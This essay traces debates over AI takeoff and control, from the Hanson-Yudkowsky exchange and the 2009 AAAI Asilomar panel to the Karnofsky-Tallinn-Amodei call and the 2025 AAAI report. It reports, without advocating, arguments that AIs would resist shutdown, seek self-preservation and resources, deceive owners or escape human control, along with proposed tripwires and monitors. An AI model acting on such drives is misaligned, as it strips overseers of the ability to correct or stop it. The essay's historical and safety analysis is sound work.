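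Limited self-improvement is already under way. AI models write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. How much this speeds up progress depends on the work that remains. If programming takes half the time in a research project, writing the code instantly would at most double the pace. If AI instantly did nine tenths of all the work, research could go ten times as fast. People and slow experiments therefore still limit the speed of the self-improvement loop that Yudkowsky described.

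Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This fits Yudkowsky's belief that better software matters more than better hardware. It does not show whether the gains came from a few deep insights or many small ones, and the gains did not leave one company alone in the lead. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which would make it hard for a small team to catch up through cleverness alone.

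*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) had earlier estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling every four to five months. That is very fast, but the growth model gives a steady rate when the exponent is 1. A rate that kept rising as AI took over more of the research would be evidence for a higher exponent. A year or two of measurements might not reveal the rise, because growth with an exponent of 1.1 looks so similar at first.

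Forecasters still disagree about how quickly AI will improve. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

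Mathematics may be a misleading guide here, because a computer can check a finished proof quickly, while a new way to train a large model may take weeks and many chips to test. But programming, which makes up a large part of AI research, shares some of the advantages of mathematics. Neither forecast bears much on locality, because AI could match every expert by 2030 in several companies at once, as Hanson would expect, or one company could move well ahead of the others in the final few months.

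Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Neither has given up his main position. In 2023, Hanson still considered a sudden local takeover unlikely, but he proposed requiring AI developers to carry insurance and to pay extra damages when an accident showed features of one, such as an AI that had improved itself or deceived its owners. The proposal extends his comparison with pit bulls. It would penalise small incidents heavily because a full takeover could leave nobody to collect damages.

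Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced and generalised much faster and earlier than he had suggested to Hanson. He takes this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than he had argued. He still predicts a takeoff, and is most confident of it once AI is well above von Neumann's level. He no longer hopes that one careful project will reach superhuman AI first, and he argues for a worldwide halt mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how to give such an AI the goals they intend.

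## The AAAI panel and the wider reception

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on a blog, and neither worked in an AI department. During the same months, a panel of leading AI researchers was studying some of the same questions for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had convened it partly because so many people outside the field were talking about superintelligent machines. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said AAAI would eventually have had to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati". He thought technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

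### The Singularity Summits

Journalists had been writing about people planning for self-improving AI for years. In April 2001, Declan McCullagh covered an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* for Wired News under the headline "Making HAL Your Pal". HAL is the computer that kills most of its ship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

From 2006 the Singularity Institute attracted larger audiences with a conference, the Singularity Summit, first held at Stanford. About 600 people attended the second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007 (Bailey, 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). More than 800 attended the October 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498 (Myers, 2009, *Machine Intelligence*).

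The Institute also invited speakers who were not its supporters. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a keynote in 2007, as Lamis (2007) reported in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told the same audience that progress in general did not seem to be speeding up. The world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century (probably a figure per person), and life expectancy had also risen steadily.

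Kurzweil answered that he was mainly forecasting information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a far better iMac cost $1,149. But Norvig's figures pointed to the same doubt Hanson had raised in 1998, about whether better computers were making everything else improve faster. Norvig had not denied that computers themselves were improving quickly.

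Other speakers discussed control. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, argued against fixed moral rules by asking how the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law code, would deal with the accounting fraud at Enron. Bailey checked and found that the code did have a rule against fraud, but it applied to herdsmen who lied about the number of newborn animals. Hall wanted to give AIs something like a conscience and to publish their source code so outsiders could inspect it.

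James Hughes, who ran a think tank on emerging technologies, suggested that only governments should own dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey objected that governments had caused most of the twentieth century's violent deaths, and that nobody could permanently stop others from building AIs in secret. He concluded that people should hope the Institute built a Friendly AI first, which was the Institute's own argument. He did not ask whether a small nonprofit could build one.

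### The sceptics in IEEE Spectrum

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, executive editor Glenn Zorpette argued that believers wanted to escape death and had therefore chosen dates for the Singularity early enough to save themselves. He thought conscious machines were possible. He considered the brain a very odd computer whose functions engineers would eventually reproduce, but perhaps in 400 years rather than 25.

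A forecast is suspect when its date suits the forecaster. This objection applies more to Kurzweil, who hoped to live indefinitely, than to people who thought a superhuman machine might kill everyone.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked the claim that technology was accelerating by comparing his life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of information technology and better contraception. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism, and thought that economic growth was not the same as faster invention.

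Nordmann also criticised forecasters for extending short trends. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts expected such links to match speech by 2020. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 6,000 bits a minute on the same measure. If the rate kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, but if it kept rising by 38 bits every four years, it would reach only 173. The forecast therefore depended on which growth pattern people assumed from two measurements. Nordmann thought the real limit was the great concentration a user needed to send each bit.

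The abstract of the science writer John Horgan's *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) cites the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who said that every brain is unique and constantly changes with experience. In an updated version, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan argued that nobody could merge minds with machines or upload them without first learning how neurons encode information. That requirement is a serious problem for uploading and for the more ambitious of Vinge's brain interfaces. It does not apply to an AI that works differently from a brain, and developers later built large language models without finding the neural code.

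None of these criticisms addresses recursive self-improvement. One of Nordmann's online readers, TomC, pointed out that a history of accelerating technology was only supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anyone could build a self-improving AI. Hanson's economic article in the same issue came closer to that question, and Vinge discussed it in the closing essay. In the passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reproduces, Vinge imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the rise of humans among the animals and partly on fast computer worms such as Slammer. But a worm only copies itself, so its speed is little evidence of how quickly a program can become more intelligent.

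The Institute invited both Zorpette and Horgan to its 2008 Summit, along with Minsky and Intel's chief technology officer, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008*. Some scientists were sceptical only about the dates. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI might exist within a century, but he thought this less likely than enthusiasts did, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

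### The meeting at Asilomar

AAAI lists 25 members of its panel, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car Stanley won a desert race in 2005. AAAI asked them to review concerns about the loss of human control, and mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity. Neither Good nor Vinge was on the panel, nor was anyone from the Singularity Institute.

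The members worked in three groups. David McAllester, who led the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on the pace and control of AI. Milind Tambe's group considered disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. After several months of calls and emails, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975, soon after they learned to move genes between organisms. They had halted some experiments for fear of biological hazards, and the conference led to guidelines that let the work continue. Paul Berg, who organised the conference, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before the two sides became entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food.

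In their August 2009 interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman said they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They admired the sense of responsibility of the biologists who had met there earlier, and wanted to write a report as clear as theirs. Otherwise they thought the two situations were very different, because the biologists had faced sudden and urgent developments, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

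### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity", and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted people to pay more attention to the good AI could do and to problems they could already work on.

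The panel nevertheless recommended some of the research that the planners wanted. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems might behave would be valuable, so that fewer systems would behave unexpectedly. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely, distinguish its possible forms, and study how likely and how dangerous each was.

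That last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the panel's confidence. If nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for assuring the public that the likelihood was low. It could reasonably have said that nobody had made a convincing case. Horvitz and Selman referred to the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable, but the report does not state them.

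The panel mostly judged the planners' concerns premature without answering their arguments. Its report came closest to making an argument when it cited the history of slow progress. That history is decent evidence that human-level AI was not about to arrive in 2009, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once an AI could do AI research, which was the subject of Good's argument and of the debate about takeoff. Horvitz and Selman also did not discuss Omohundro's reasons for expecting an AI to resist being switched off.

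The panel's members did not all agree. A few months after the meeting, McAllester discussed the Singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described the conversation in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers. An "AI Chain Reaction" would come later, in which a computer improves itself and then repeats the process. He would not commit to a date, but thought computers might surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and were certain to do so eventually.

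The chairman of the group that examined the intelligence explosion therefore expected something very similar to one. The interim report describes "overall" scepticism and mentions no dissent. Fortnow believed that humans think in ways computers never can and that there would never be a Singularity. Chatbots based on large language models reached the first of McAllester's milestones in the early 2020s.

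The final report had still not appeared in 2012, when a book about the Singularity reprinted the interim one as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) with two responses. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's conclusions reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might still come fairly soon, pointed to deep learning as a promising field, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was more content and agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and computers, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome. He also thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more people would join the work over time.

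### Why researchers changed their minds

About five years after the panel, Selman recalled its mood in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. Members had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. They found the warnings, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist" and perhaps exaggerated. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

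Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods of planning, reasoning and learning, assuming that some other system would supply a description of the world. No system could do this, so even Stanley had driven more or less "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to all those methods.

The improvement came from deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. It had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, which Selman took as support for Moravec's view that hardware was the main obstacle. He noted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing more in AI than anyone had before.

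On this account, researchers changed their minds because of new results, not because anyone had found a better argument for an intelligence explosion or answered an old objection to one. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new results arrive, but safety work may take decades, so waiting for such results is a poor way to decide when to begin it. The surprise over neural networks also weakens the panel's main reason for reassurance, because experts who had not foreseen a breakthrough in their own field could not be very sure that the next one was far away.

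Selman found no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments and ban the most dangerous ones, but a ban on lethal autonomous drones would leave the underlying technology in cars and trading systems. He preferred to build safeguards into AI, such as provable limits on its behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. On one slide he recommended "Friendly AI by design", which he credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

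Russell chaired a session called "What If We Succeed?" at a major AI conference in 2013. The speakers included Thrun and a former AAAI president, as well as Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford (Bryson, 2013, *IJCAI 2013 Panel*). In 2009, AAAI had discussed the futurists' ideas without inviting the futurists.

Horvitz thought the 2009 panel had raised more questions than a single study could settle, so in 2014 he arranged for Stanford University to host a study that would last a hundred years and issue a report every five years. In his framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he asked how people might lose control of a superintelligence and what research would make this less likely. He still expected the harm from delays in using AI, for instance in hospitals, to outweigh many of the concerns. He also worried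 that premature anxiety might slow or stop useful research.

### Amodei and the bomb

The Institute's plans also had critics who took the danger seriously. On 10 May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported its work. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later the head of Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the paraphrased transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

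Tallinn thought the Institute's greatest contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He also wanted it to develop practical tools, such as hidden tripwires that would shut an AI down if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky compared developing such tools to trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, and said he felt like someone looking for a cure for his own terminal disease. Even if it was too early for such tools, doing nothing seemed much worse to him.

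Amodei suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's understanding of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, with the possible exception of Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and startups. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the Institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or one very different from what people imagined, and that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

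Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb. But he thought that if nobody present knew anything about bombs, their suggestions might not help the bomb squad when it came, and they should work on something else.

Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, because human intelligence had transformed the planet in 100,000 years. He argued that a machine as far above humans as humans are above insects would surely do the same, so anyone who thought the Institute's work could not be useful had to prove it. Tallinn gave a good reason to worry about AI, but he did not answer Amodei, who was asking whether the Institute understood the danger well enough to reduce it.

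Over the following week, Karnofsky and Tallinn argued by email about a safer kind of AI. Karnofsky imagined a program that predicts the results of possible actions and reports them, much as Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. It would not need to rewrite its own code or pursue any goal. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable because somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carried out that action. His example was a program querying it for what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought connecting a car to Google Maps in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

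Tallinn was right that a predictor would not stay just a predictor for long. Companies have since found it easy and very tempting to turn one into an agent. A language model begins as a program that predicts text, and developers make it an agent with a fairly simple loop that prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and feeds back the result. Karnofsky had also expected that people would have to understand general intelligence before they could program it, because learning by trial and error would require a perfect simulation of the world. Developers needed neither that understanding nor a perfect simulation, because their models could learn from an enormous written record of the world.

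Amodei also guessed correctly about companies. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and AI developed in a way the Institute had not planned for. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, now builds some of the most capable AIs to make the technology safer, so his warning about setting off the bomb applies to it as well.

### The 2025 report

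AAAI convened another panel on the future of AI research in 2024. Seven members of the 2009 panel, including Horvitz and Selman, took part, and so did Brooks. AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025, with a chapter on general AI and another on ethics and safety, chaired by Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University.

The safety chapter treats loss of control as a serious possibility. It presents the argument that objectives are hard to specify correctly, so AIs will very likely pursue the wrong ones, and humans will be unable to stop them. Conitzer and Russell added that self-preservation and acquiring resources are "logical necessities" for almost any objective. This claim is stronger than Omohundro's, and Shah's objection applies to it, since the drives follow only for some kinds of goal. They called existing methods of alignment (making AIs do what people really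 want) "extremely brittle" and asked what early signs might show that AIs were escaping human control.

The chapter suggests another reason for the scepticism of 2009. AI researchers had lost funding and respect by repeatedly promising too much. Before deep learning succeeded, even many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. The panel's members therefore had professional reasons to distance themselves from the Singularity, whatever they thought of Good's argument.

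The 2009 panel's advice on near-term dangers has held up much better. It warned that criminals might use AI to gather information about people and deceive them. It knew of no such cases, but recommended research on defences in advance. By 2025, romance scammers were using AI to change their faces during live video calls.

AAAI also surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 75% named misinformation as a pressing challenge and 59% named privacy. About 56% thought that researchers on short-term and long-term risks should coordinate more. On general AI, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it, and that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing it directly. Respondents answered no later than early 2025, and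 AI has advanced a great deal since then, so a survey today might find less doubt about scaling.
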